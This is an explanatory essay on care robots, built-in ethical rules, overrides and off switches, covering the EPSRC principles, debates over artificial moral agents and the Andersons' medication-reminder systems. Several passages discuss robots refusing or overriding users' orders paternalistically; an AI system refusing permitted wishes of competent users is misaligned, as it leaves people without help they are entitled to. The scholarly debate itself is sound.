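# Should a care robot have built-in ethical rules and an off switch?

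## What is a care robot, and what can its designers build in?

A care robot gives physical, practical or social help to its user, a person who is old, ill or disabled. The user may not own the robot. A hospital, an insurer or a relative may have bought it, and the manufacturer often maintains its software. Designers have to decide what the robot does when the user gives an order that could hurt the user or somebody else, and who can stop the robot when it goes wrong.

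### What care robots do

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, lists the jobs that people expect of a robot in the home. It should bring food, drink and medicine, and remind the user to take them. It should help the user lie down, sit up, wash and get from the bed to the living room. It should also react if the user falls or stops moving, and provide some entertainment. Misselhorn knew only of prototypes of such a robotic butler. One prototype is the Care-O-bot, which Sorell and Draper (2014) discuss in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*. It can fetch and carry household objects, learn when the user usually gets up, give reminders of appointments and register a fall. They also credit it with "presence", meaning that a person in the same room no longer feels alone.

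The robots that people live with in 2026 do less. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that some people have likened to a coat rack. It helps Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire who has a traumatic brain injury and dementia. His wife Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair and could not find enough home care workers. Several times a day, the robot rolls out of the hallway to prompt Brian. It asks whether he wants to exercise and plays a workout video on its screen if he says yes. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the robot as a pilot.

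ElliQ, from the company Intuition Robotics, has spread further. It looks like a small table lamp and can talk but not fetch things. It starts conversations, gives medicine reminders and checks in on the user every day. It can also alert clinicians when the user's condition seems to have changed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*. In March 2026 Washington became the first US state to let Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pay for the device. Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI* reports that Wisconsin, Florida and New York supply it to selected groups. According to the company's own 2026 release on PR Newswire, ElliQ is in "thousands of homes". In a Washington pilot 95 per cent of participants reported less loneliness, but Fierce Healthcare does not say how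 many people took part or mention a comparison group.

Chinese families are buying similar machines. *养老机器人叩响百姓门* (2026), from the financial portal 中财网, describes a 71-year-old woman in Beijing who has high blood pressure and lives alone. Her daughter paid more than 20,000 yuan for a robot that wakes her, reminds her to take her pills and contacts the family if she falls. The daughter can also look in on her through a phone app.

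Care robots are less advanced at lifting people than at talking to them, although care workers would most welcome help with lifting. In a survey reported in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), 115 South Korean nursing home workers rated moving residents between bed, wheelchair and bath as the heaviest part of their job, at 72.3 points out of 100. An employee of a care home in Chongqing told 中财网 that robots can help to turn a person in bed but cannot do it alone. Older people have somewhat different priorities. Among the 104 people aged 65 and over whom the Korean researchers also surveyed, the most popular single item was a safety check during bathing and bathroom use, and nearly a third worried about a robot touching their body.

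Most care robots in homes today give reminders, monitor their users and keep them company. A robot that can also carry a glass, a pill box or a person raises harder questions, because it can leave users without what they asked for if it refuses and can directly cause harm if it obeys.

### Three kinds of user

Whether a robot should ever refuse an order depends a good deal on who gives it.

Philosophers who write about care robots usually imagine a user who is old and physically frail but mentally sound. Sorell and Draper concentrate on people who still meet the legal standard for making a will or signing a contract but have lost strength and mobility. The robot makes up for their weak legs or poor grip. Sorell and Draper see no reason to treat these people differently from younger adults, who have the right to make their own mistakes and live with the results.

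A disabled person may direct the robot as a substitute for their own limbs. For instance, someone who cannot use their arms can have a feeding robot bring the fork to their mouth. Long home trials are still newsworthy, and The Korea Daily mentions a Cornell University study in which such a robot spent a month in a home. A refusal means something different to this user, because a robot arm that won't pick up a cigarette takes away a freedom that people who can use their own hands have. Sorell and Draper themselves doubt that conclusions about older users apply to disabled people in general.

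Some users, such as Brian Marquis, have dementia or another cognitive impairment. The robot prompts him to drink because he may not think of it himself. An order from such a user may reflect a settled wish or momentary confusion. Whether a person can decide for themselves also depends on the decision. They may be able to choose lunch but not to understand what happens if they skip a heart drug.

The groups overlap, and a person can move from one to another within a few years, but the literature doesn't cover them equally. Misselhorn limits the proposal in *Machine Ethics in Care* to people without cognitive impairment, and Sorell and Draper assume nearly complete cognitive functioning. Some people who already have care robots fall outside these limits. The New Hampshire pilot serves a man with dementia, and Washington offers ElliQ to adults with intellectual disabilities.

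### Autonomy, dependence and paternalism

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to run their life by their own values, including by taking risks. It differs from independence, which Sorell and Draper define as being able to carry out one's goals without the permission, help or material resources of others. Their example is a person who chooses a sailor's life but owns no boat. The choice is autonomous, but the person can't act on it unless a shipping company offers a job. An old woman who decides for herself when to get up, but needs a robot's arm to do it, is in much the same position.

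For care robots, dependence means relying on the robot or the company behind it so much that losing it would harm the user. A robot can increase a person's autonomy and dependence at the same time, for example by freeing them from waiting for a nurse while making them reliant on its manufacturer.

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Misselhorn fears robots that treat people in need of care like children and force a healthy lifestyle on them. A robot that withholds whisky to protect the user's liver is acting paternalistically, but one that refuses to help the user hit a visitor is not, because the refusal protects the visitor.

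### Implicit and explicit moral agents

There are two rather different ways to make a machine behave decently, and the usual names for them come from the philosopher James Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its design already contains the ethical considerations, typically safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals. It does no reasoning about honesty or theft. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information about a situation, works out what should be done and can find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. (Other writers say "moral agent" and mean the same.)

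Moor's scheme also includes ethical impact agents, which rank below implicit and explicit agents. They merely have good or bad effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Full ethical agents rank above the other kinds and have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Designers of care robots choose between implicit and explicit agency or combine them.

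An explicit moral agent represents the actions available to it and picks one by moral criteria. Misselhorn compares this to a chess program, which represents the position on the board and picks a move that helps it to win. Neither needs to be conscious, and Misselhorn holds that an explicit moral agent of this kind cannot bear responsibility for what it does.

In a care robot, an arm too weak to bruise anyone is an example of implicit morality. A reminder program is explicit if it estimates the harm of a missed dose, weighs that against the user's right to refuse and decides whether to call a nurse. Many designs fall in between, such as a fixed rule against carrying a knife towards a person. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree. Moor also thought that designers should aim for more than implicit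 agency, a view that other philosophers dispute.

### What designers can build in

The main options are these.

- Plain obedience: the robot does what the user tells it to do. Even this takes some design. The Care-O-bot can tell its user from a visitor and gives the user's orders more authority.
- Physical limits: low force, low speed or a light body limit the damage whatever the software does. ABC News mentions the danger that a humanoid robot will trip and fall near somebody with limited mobility. A designer can largely remove that danger by choosing a different body.
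- Explicit ethical rules: constraints or decision procedures that can make the robot refuse, question or change an action on moral grounds.
- An override: a human command that cancels or changes one decision of the robot while it keeps running.
- An off switch: any control, on the robot or remote, by which a person ends its activity altogether. Safety engineers distinguish several other kinds of stop, including stops that the robot triggers itself.

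One robot can have nearly all of these. It might obey most orders, have a weak arm, refuse to hand over a double dose, accept a spoken command that cancels other refusals, and carry a red button on its back. Misselhorn proposes a robot that combines some of them. It learns how its user ranks moral values, lets the user override its decisions at any point, and monitors itself, turning itself off if it finds a safety problem.

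Designers might combine these options because a care robot can cause harm for different reasons. For example, a user or visitor may order it to do something harmful, and an obedient robot will comply. Limiting the robot's force softens a blow but doesn't prevent it from giving someone the wrong tablets. An off switch helps only if someone other than the person giving the order can reach it in time. Ethical rules directly address harmful orders, provided the robot can recognise the harm.

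At other times the robot wrongly refuses a harmless order. For example, it might refuse to bring butter because it has mistaken a heart patient's records for the user's. An override would let the user get the butter, whereas turning the robot off would not, and would also disable the fall alarm.

If a robot malfunctions, such as when a sensor fails and a gripper keeps closing on the user's wrist, there may be no decision for anyone to override, and a crashed program will not process a spoken command. Designers can help protect the user from such failures with a motor too weak to break bone and a switch that cuts the power without going through the software.

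The options can also conflict. If the user can override every refusal, an ethical rule only makes the robot give a warning before it obeys, but if nobody can override a refusal, it stands even when the rule is wrong.

### Four difficult orders

A user might tell a care robot to leave out tonight's pill. Misselhorn discusses a similar case from Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics, in which a competent adult refuses a medicine that a doctor has prescribed. In one version, the patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. A competent adult may refuse treatment, but the harm that could follow depends on the pill, and missing a heart drug is more serious than missing a vitamin tablet. The robot is also there partly because people forget and get confused. The same request can come from a user who has thought it over or from one who wrongly believes they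 took the pill an hour ago.

A user with an alcohol problem might tell a care robot to bring her a whisky. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, ran a poll on a case like this, involving Emma, a fictional 68-year-old whose doctor has told her to stop drinking and who is too frail to fetch things for herself. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results from 325 responses. More than three quarters said that the robot should comply at least some of the time if Emma owns it, but fewer than half said so if someone else does. VICE's *Should Robots Help Us Eat and Drink Ourselves to Death* describes the respondents as the think tank's own members, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion. They do raise the possibility that the owner's wishes may count as well as the user's health and choice. Emma's addiction complicates the case further,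 because it is unclear whether her craving is part of the values she wants to live by.

A user might ask a care robot to come along on a steep walk. The walk might harm the user, but they would also get something good from it. The philosopher Tom Sorell, in *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be*, argues that everyone, robots included, should respect a competent adult's decision as long as only minor injury results. But nobody knows beforehand how bad the injury will be, and Sorell and Draper admit that a fall that counts as minor at 45 may not at 90. Refusing may not prevent the walk either, because the user may go alone.

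Suppose a user tells the robot to take the neighbour's walking stick. The neighbour stands to lose, so the user's autonomy is a weak reason to obey, and refusing would not be paternalistic. But the robot may not be able to tell whether this is theft. The neighbour may have lent the stick, or it may belong to the user, and the robot's arm would move the same way in every case. One entry described in Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* dealt with a similar problem by linking objects to people, so that the robot would deliver a police officer's work documents only to the officer. That works where someone has recorded who owns what. A robot with no such rule can end up helping a thief. In the film *Robot and Frank*, as VICE recounts, a retired jewel thief finds that his home-help robot makes an excellent accomplice in burglary.

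## Does a care robot need ethical rules of its own?

Most people who would give a robot its own rules for handling such orders work in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act on moral criteria. Their critics would rather make machines safe and hold people responsible for them. Both groups want the robot to behave decently, but they disagree about who or what should do the moral thinking, and when.

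### The argument from living at home

For home care, Misselhorn argues roughly as follows.

1. Robots could let people who need care stay in their own homes for longer, which would add to their autonomy.
2. Robots can do this only if human carers don't have to supervise them all the time.
3. An unsupervised robot will run into situations in which its actions matter morally.
4. It therefore needs some capacity to make moral decisions.

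Other versions are more sweeping. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, by the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), quotes Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". In this debate, "artificial moral agent" usually means an explicit moral agent. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson defend a more modest claim in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply whose contributors answer separately and often disagree. The Andersons hold that machines whose independent actions have ethical significance are coming anyway, so they will need ethical principles.

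The premise about supervision is weaker than it looks, because supervision comes in degrees. If a user refuses a pill, the robot could ring a nurse or a relative and wait, and there is usually time for that. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, who contributed to the joint reply, objects that machines that stop and wait whenever a situation calls for moral judgement would not be autonomous and would lose their appeal. The strength of his objection depends on how often the robot has to ask. A niece could put up with one call a week, but ten a day would bring back the supervision the family bought the robot to avoid.

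The claim that unsupervised robots end up in morally charged situations is harder to deny, but that may be because it is so broad. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz holds that any ordinary decision can turn into a moral dilemma if someone could come to harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that leaked personal data is also a harm, so by this standard every internet-connected phone, fridge and kettle would need ethics. They argue that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, and its trainers make it safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, software that monitors emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, while the human operator still decides what to do.

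Fossa doesn't think Corti settles the matter, because a person is still doing the job. If a task takes moral judgement when a human does it, then giving the whole task to a machine also gives it the moral role. A nurse on a medicine round carries pills but also notices when somebody refuses one and works out what to do. If a designer automates only the carrying, a person still has to be there to make that judgement.

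Even if the robot takes on a moral role, it may not need to reason morally. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, thinks the care robots of 2019 could do right by following instructions of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The programmers use moral principles to write the instructions, and the robot only has to establish the facts. Rosas expects robots to need moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move about freely, and perhaps earlier if people want them to make patients feel loved. In Misselhorn's chess comparison, the designers cannot prescribe a move for every position. If life at home is that varied, Rosas's instructions won't cover every situation. A robotic butler might meet one they don't cover, though a reminder device probably won't.

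The argument shows that somebody has to decide what an unsupervised robot will do when its user refuses a pill, but not that the robot itself has to decide.

### Robots as tools

The best-known statement of the opposing view came out of a British retreat in September 2010, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran with its arts counterpart. The participants drafted five principles, which appeared online in 2011 and which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint with a commentary. In short:

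- Robots are multi-use tools, and nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
- Robots are products, so their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Robots are manufactured artefacts, and designers should not use illusions of emotion or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
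- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

All five are rules for people. The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics partly because they tell robots how to behave, as if robots were people. The group gives the example of a care robot that collects information about a vulnerable person around the clock and sends it to a hospital. This may benefit the person's health, but designers have to balance it against privacy and the right to refuse treatment. The commentary mentions off switches as one way to do this.

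Bryson (2016), one of the drafters, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the research council feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. But the academics had all seen people become confused about what robots are, and they worried that companies and governments could exploit this confusion by setting robots up as responsible for human lives.

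In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) argues that robots are neither living nor simply mechanical, and that people will treat them as more than tools no matter how clearly their makers show that they are machines. This could affect how a lonely user responds to a robot's advice, but it is a weak reason to give the robot ethical rules.

In *Robot*, the AI researcher Brigitte Krenn (2015) treats robots as tools and concludes that a robot "should not be ethical by itself; it should be ethically used". Krenn therefore argues that designers should build implicit moral agents, which are robots with constraints that rule out unethical results. Krenn looks for the right constraints with MEESTAR, a German set of questions for assessing assistive technology in a particular person's life. The questions cover care, self-determination, safety, privacy, fairness, participation and self-image.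 Assessors rate each use of the technology on a four-step scale from harmless to unacceptable, considering the standpoints of the individual, the organisation and society.

Krenn also observes that the EPSRC principles leave out robots' growing ability to learn and act on their own, and asks what an ethically aware care robot would need. To avoid paternalism, the robot would need a model of the user's self-esteem, strategies from nursing science, a long-term memory and the ability to discuss all this with the user. To keep the user from losing skills, it would have to judge what she can still do and step in only when necessary. This requires computer models of the user's physical condition, which nobody had developed in 2015. Krenn leaves some matters, such as who gets a robot and who pays for it, entirely to politics.

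Krenn thinks implicit morality is not enough to protect a user's privacy. Encryption and access controls can protect stored data, but a robot that talks to the user, her family and her nurses also has to recognise who is in front of it and work out what the user would want that person to know. Krenn thinks this requires an explicit moral agent.

### The other reasons for moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins go further than Krenn and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They argue against several reasons for building such robots, including the claim that they are inevitable.

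One reason to give a care robot ethical rules is that moral competence would stop it from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always made dangerous machines safer by adding features such as guards on lawn mowers, or by restricting where people use them, as with keeping chainsaws away from children. They say a robot designed to prevent harm should be called safe, and that calling it moral invites users to believe it cares about them. The Andersons answer that ethics means taking the best available action, which can involve some harm. For example, a robot minding a child might rightly push him over to keep him from running in front of a car.

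Another argument for giving robots moral competence is that engineers can't program the right response in advance if they can't predict what a sophisticated robot will do. The critics would restrict the robot's setting instead. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but it does no harm because it can only play Go. Poulsen and colleagues are divided on this. The philosopher Erica Neely doubts that restriction can work for machines that must handle a wide range of situations. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who helped to draft the EPSRC principles and has also built experimental ethical robots, thinks that all robots are somewhat unpredictable in the real world and doesn't see moral ones as a special case. Restriction suits a feeding arm bolted to a table but is much harder to apply to a robot that fetches whatever its user asks for.

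Some machine ethicists expect moral robots to win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, its designers or the process of development, and they find it inconsistent to call a machine both unpredictable and trustworthy. Winfield is sceptical too, and thinks explanations would do more good. An old person should be able to ask "what would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer. If the robot then behaves as she expects, she may come to trust it, whether or not it has any ethics.

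Moral robots might also refuse to take part in wrongdoing. The critics worry that it is often unclear what counts as wrong. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects alcohol and won't start. Neely calls preventing misuse a "pretty bad reason" for moral machines, since people can misuse almost any object. Winfield warns that hackers could corrupt the ethical rules.

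The most ambitious claim is that robots could reason about morality better than people, because they are impartial and never tire. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this assumes an agreed standard of moral truth, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. The Andersons would let machines act alone only where there is a consensus about what is right. Neely replies that humans don't wait for philosophers to settle ethics before acting. Winfield, who has tested such robots, says they are in no sense better moral reasoners than humans.

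Finally, building moral machines might teach us about human morality. The critics doubt it, because people do not reason by applying ethical theories. Winfield disagrees and regards this possible insight as the best reason for the research. However, it only justifies laboratory work, not putting such a robot in a pensioner's home.

Winfield also called the proposed moratorium premature, because in 2019 the only explicit moral agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue more convincingly against the general reasons for building such agents than against the case for using them in particular care tasks, which they hardly discuss.

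### What safety design leaves over

Ben Byford, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks the dispute over "moral" and "safe" is about words, since the same feature has the same effect under either name. Some of the defenders' own examples support this. Adam Poulsen describes a self-driving wheelchair with sensors that stop it before it hits anything. An impatient user can take over the steering, but the chair locks the user out if a collision is close. Poulsen counts letting the user drive as an ethical decision by the chair, but an engineer could build the same chair with a joystick and a distance sensor without mentioning ethics.

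The Andersons give a similar answer to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's question of whether a robot should fetch an old person a fourth glass of wine. If the doctor has asked the robot to get in touch when the patient drinks more than a certain amount, they say, the robot should contact the doctor and refuse the wine. But in that case the doctor has already weighed the considerations, and the robot only has to check whether the patient has passed the limit.

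Fossa describes a patient who is very weak but of sound judgement and decides to stop eating. Her robot goes on feeding her, gently and without any risk of injury. The robot is safe, but it is arguably wronging her. A designer could prevent this with a fixed rule that the robot never feeds anyone who turns the food away. However, a user with dementia may push the spoon away because she is startled, then eat happily ten minutes later. The designer could add a second attempt, then a limit on attempts, then an exception for people who have said they want no more food. At some point, it may be simpler to have the robot weigh the considerations itself.

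Neely thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. A grabber for reaching high shelves doesn't evaluate whether it is picking up a sock or a syringe of heroin, and its owner wouldn't want it to. A robot that serves as a second pair of hands should likewise bring the fourth glass. A robot that the user has accepted as a guardian of her health should probably refuse, because she has agreed to some paternalism. Yet patients may withdraw from treatment, and for someone in palliative care the pleasure may matter more than the damage. Neely concludes that a care robot could well be better with moral reasoning, since it could take all of this into account.

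That seems right for some cases, but fewer than Neely suggests. A nurse can record once that a user is in palliative care, for example. Cases remain hard when the relevant facts change from day to day, no designer has foreseen the combination and nobody can be reached in time. Krenn's privacy problem is close to such a case. Suppose a user tells the robot on Monday that she has found a lump, and on Tuesday her daughter asks it how she is. A cautious default, such as telling the daughter to ask her mother, would often be enough, but it would be a poor answer if the mother had collapsed.

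### Who answers for a robot that decides?

A carer who withholds a heart pill can be called to account if the patient dies, but according to the EPSRC principles, the Andersons and Misselhorn, a robot cannot be. Misselhorn also says that the behaviour of explicit moral agents is hard to foresee and control. Together these points are an objection to such robots, because only people can answer for a robot's decision, and they may not have foreseen it.

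*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the view that machines cannot be responsible, while *Moral zombies* argues that algorithms are not moral agents and that we may never build ones that fully match what human moral agents do. Even if a robot could in some sense be responsible, a bereaved family would still want a person or a company to compensate them.

The principles deal with this by requiring that every robot be traceable to somebody. Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the one for cars, or a searchable online licence that names the maker and the person who acquired the robot. They accept that a designer and a user may share the blame, for instance when a design fault combines with a user's modification. The family could use a register to find out whom to approach first, but not whether the fault lay with the company that set the threshold for calling a nurse,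 the doctor who entered the prescription or the son who switched off the alerts.

Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argues that as soon as a robot takes over from a person, that person's responsibility passes to others or everyone overlooks it. What would once have counted as a carer's negligence may come to look like difficulty in operating a machine. This problem arises with an obedient robot as much as with one that has ethical rules, so it is not an objection to the rules in particular.

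Ethical rules could even make it easier to hold people to account, depending on how designers build them. The Andersons want the robot to be able to justify every action by citing the principle behind it, and they want people to be able to inspect the cases from which it learned that principle. An investigator could then see that the robot ranked the user's refusal above the risk of a missed dose, and ask who approved that ranking. The investigator could not trace the decision this way if the robot had learned its behaviour from data in a way that nobody can inspect. The responsibility objection is therefore stronger against opaque learning than against written rules.

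### Starting from the care

Care ethicists ask what good care consists of and which parts of it a robot should do before they ask how the robot should reason. Van Wynsberghe builds on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work and seeing how the person responds. The matching values are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, and van Wynsberghe wants designers to apply them from the start.

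*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) applies this approach to lifting a patient out of bed. As a means to an end, lifting involves raising the patient at a suitable angle, speed and force and setting them down safely in a wheelchair. But it is also a moment when a vulnerable person learns to trust a carer, and that trust later helps the patient to be honest about symptoms and to take medicines. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would let a robot do the part that serves an outside goal, as long as it doesn't take over the part that is valuable as care in itself.

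This works best where a carer can do the rest. For example, a robot can take the patient's weight while a nurse talks to them. The argument for ethical rules, however, is based on homes where no carer is present for much of the day. There, the choice may be between being lifted by a robot and staying in bed.

Looking at the whole practice of care can reveal harms that neither safety features nor ethical rules would prevent. Boddington imagines a hospital robot that helps patients to drink, never spills and never scalds anyone. Better hydration leads some patients to wet the bed, so busy staff fit catheters, and some of those patients never regain continence. Others fall on the way to the toilet. The robot has done nothing wrong. Someone who knew the ward could have foreseen the problem and arranged for more help at night.

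Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, try to combine care ethics with principles built into the robot. They agree that general rules are too crude for real situations, and they accept that robots cannot feel sympathy. Their robot would instead adjust its behaviour when people approve or disapprove of it, guided by two principles, respect for autonomy and attention to vulnerability. Learning from approval is risky, since a user may well approve of a robot that never mentions her pills. The two principles are supposed to correct for that, but Pirni and colleagues give neither priority, even in extreme conflicts. If a frail but competent user refused her heart drug, the robot would still need some other way to decide what to do.

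## How are ethical rules built into a robot?

To settle conflicts between moral principles, people who build ethical rules into robots have to put some kind of ranking into software.

In a top-down design, programmers give the robot a principle and the robot applies it to the facts. Misselhorn describes this as a simple inference: actions with a certain feature are wrong, this action has the feature, so this action is wrong. In a bottom-up design, the robot learns patterns from many examples of human moral judgement, for instance with a neural network, instead of being given a principle. Misselhorn doubts that a purely bottom-up robot is suitable for care, because it is hard to tell when the robot has learned enough, how it will develop and why it did what it did. Hybrid designs give the robot a fixed framework of values and let it learn how to apply them.

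### Adding up pleasure and health

Two early systems, both from 2005, were utilitarian, meaning that they judged actions only by how much good they would do.

The Andersons built Jeremy with Chris Armen and named it after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Jeremy only gives advice. The user enters the possible actions and the people affected, then scores each outcome for each person from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant) and gives it a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Jeremy calculates which action has the best balance of pleasant over unpleasant outcomes.

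Suppose a tired woman is deciding whether to skip a family lunch. Staying at home would probably be pleasant for her (+1 at 0.8) but might upset her daughter a lot (−2 at 0.5), for a total of −0.2. Going might be unpleasant for her (−1 at 0.5) but would probably please her daughter (+1 at 0.8), for a total of +0.3, so Jeremy recommends lunch. If she scores her daughter's disappointment at −1 instead, the two options tie. Misselhorn warns that people who expect to gain from an action may show this kind of bias and underestimate its effect on others.

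Christopher Cloos's Utilibot was a plan for a mobile robot that considers only its own user's health and wellbeing. One part represents the user's health, based on a medical questionnaire and measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Another represents how the home affects the user's health. A decision network combines the two and estimates how useful each possible action would be, and a "wellness planner" picks the best. If the readings suggest a heart attack, the robot can ask about chest pain and nausea, call an ambulance or give aspirin.

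Misselhorn objects that the Utilibot collects and passes on a lot of sensitive data, and that its design doesn't consider privacy. Its calculation includes privacy only if it affects the user's health. The same is true of anything else the user values, even if it matters more to her than her health.

### Learning a principle from four cases

The Andersons came to doubt utilitarianism too, particularly its fairness. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one outweighs it. Ross relied on human intuition to settle conflicts between duties. A robot has no such intuition, so the Andersons needed a principle for settling them.

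They used three duties from medical ethics:

- respect for autonomy: accept and support the patient's own decisions
- non-maleficence: do the patient no harm
- beneficence: help the patient, and prevent or relieve harm

Each possible action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for a strong fulfilment. Misselhorn gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. The patient understands the consequences, and the likely complications are not too serious. If the nurse accepts the refusal, the scores are +2 for autonomy, −1 for non-maleficence and −1 for beneficence. If the nurse keeps trying to persuade the patient, the scores are −1 for autonomy and +1 for each of the other two duties. Persuasion gets −1 for autonomy rather than −2 because it is milder than force.

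Adding up the scores would favour persuasion by 1 to 0. The Andersons instead asked what ethicists would do and looked for a rule that matched their answers. This kind of dilemma has 18 possible score profiles. The Andersons gave four of them, with the ethicists' verdicts, to a program that used inductive logic programming, a way of deriving explicit rules from examples. The program produced a principle that also gave the accepted answer in the other 14.

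*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) quotes the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The religious patient's refusal seems fully autonomous, so the nurse should accept it. The Andersons were excited that a machine had found a principle nobody had stated before. But all 18 profiles describe one dilemma with the same two options, so fitting the remaining 14 is little evidence of how well the principle would work in other parts of care.

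The Andersons put the principle into two programs. MedEthEx advises people by asking questions about a case, turning the answers into scores, and giving a recommendation with a justification. EthEl reminds an older person to take medicine and decides when to tell a relative or a medical service about a refusal. A doctor or nurse enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm missing it could do, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long each effect takes to appear. EthEl's scores change as the hours pass, and it gives a reminder or calls someone once the principle favours doing so. A simpler device might call the doctor after every third refusal, whether the user was refusing a heart drug or a vitamin tablet.

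The Andersons installed this procedure in a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall that can walk, talk, recognise faces and bring someone their pills. Their robot decided how often to remind a patient to take a medicine. In Scientific American they also described an imagined care-home robot that gives the television remote to one resident because another had watched her own favourite programme the day before.

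### A refused pill in numbers

The Andersons later wrote GenEth, a program that helps ethicists develop such principles by asking them about cases. An early paper on it, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson's *GENETH*, shows how the program arrived at a new principle for medicine reminders. The principle applies when the user has refused after a reminder and the robot must either notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or leave the matter alone.

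GenEth starts with no duties and treats every action as equally good. The ethicist first enters a case in which missing a pill will harm the patient, so the robot should notify. From this, GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. It then prompts the ethicist for a case in which the robot should not notify, and the ethicist describes a pill that would only make the patient a little more comfortable. GenEth wrongly suggests a duty to minimise benefit, which the ethicist corrects. The scores then give no reason for the robot not to notify, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for what is missing, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy. Finally, the ethicist enters a pill that would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and says that the robot should notify. This case has the same scores as the comfort pill but the opposite verdict, so the ethicist removes the contradiction by widening the benefit scale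 to between −2 and +2, while harm and autonomy stay between −1 and +1.

The resulting principle compares two actions by subtracting the scores of one from the scores of the other. An action is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the harm difference is at least 1
- the benefit difference is at least 3
- the harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference at least −3 and the autonomy difference at least −1

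The harm score measures how well an action fulfils the duty to minimise harm, so a higher score means less harm. Misselhorn gives the same inequalities but refers only to a "harm difference", which could easily lead a reader to think that a higher score means more harm.

For the comfort pill, notifying scores 0 for harm, +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the user alone scores 0, −1 and +1. Subtracting the second set from the first gives 0, +2 and −2. The harm difference is below 1, the benefit difference is below 3, and the autonomy difference is below −1, so notifying meets none of the conditions. Subtracting the first set from the second gives 0, −2 and +2, which meets the last condition, so the robot leaves the user alone. The three pills compare as follows.

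| If the user misses the pill | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she will come to harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | notifies |
| she will be slightly less comfortable | 0 | +2 | −2 | leaves her alone |
| she will keep debilitating symptoms | 0 | +4 | −2 | notifies |

The principle can rank each of two actions as preferable to the other. Suppose their harm scores differ by exactly 1 and their other scores are equal. The safer action is preferable because its harm difference is 1, but the riskier action is also preferable because its harm difference of −1 still satisfies the last condition. The Andersons' own inequalities give the same result, so this is not a misprint in Misselhorn. The flaw doesn't appear in the Andersons' reminder cases because notifying and not notifying always have opposite scores there, such as +1 and −1, so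 the harm scores differ by either 0 or 2.

One could treat the result as a tie, and *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) does allow actions to rank equally. But it also says that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Treating the result as a tie would break this rule. If three actions scored −1, 0 and +1 for harm, and the same for everything else, the first would tie with the second and the second with the third, yet the third would beat the first. This would never affect a robot with only two options, but one that sorted a longer list might choose differently depending on which pair it compared first.

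Under the old principle, a fully autonomous refusal stands even if some harm follows, but under the new one the robot notifies a nurse whenever the harm difference is 1 or more, whatever the autonomy score. The Andersons explain that this dilemma needs a narrower autonomy scale, but it no longer separates a considered religious refusal from any other. A robot using that scale would report the person who turned down the antibiotic. Ringing a nurse is a smaller intrusion than pressing the patient to give in, though the patient may disagree.

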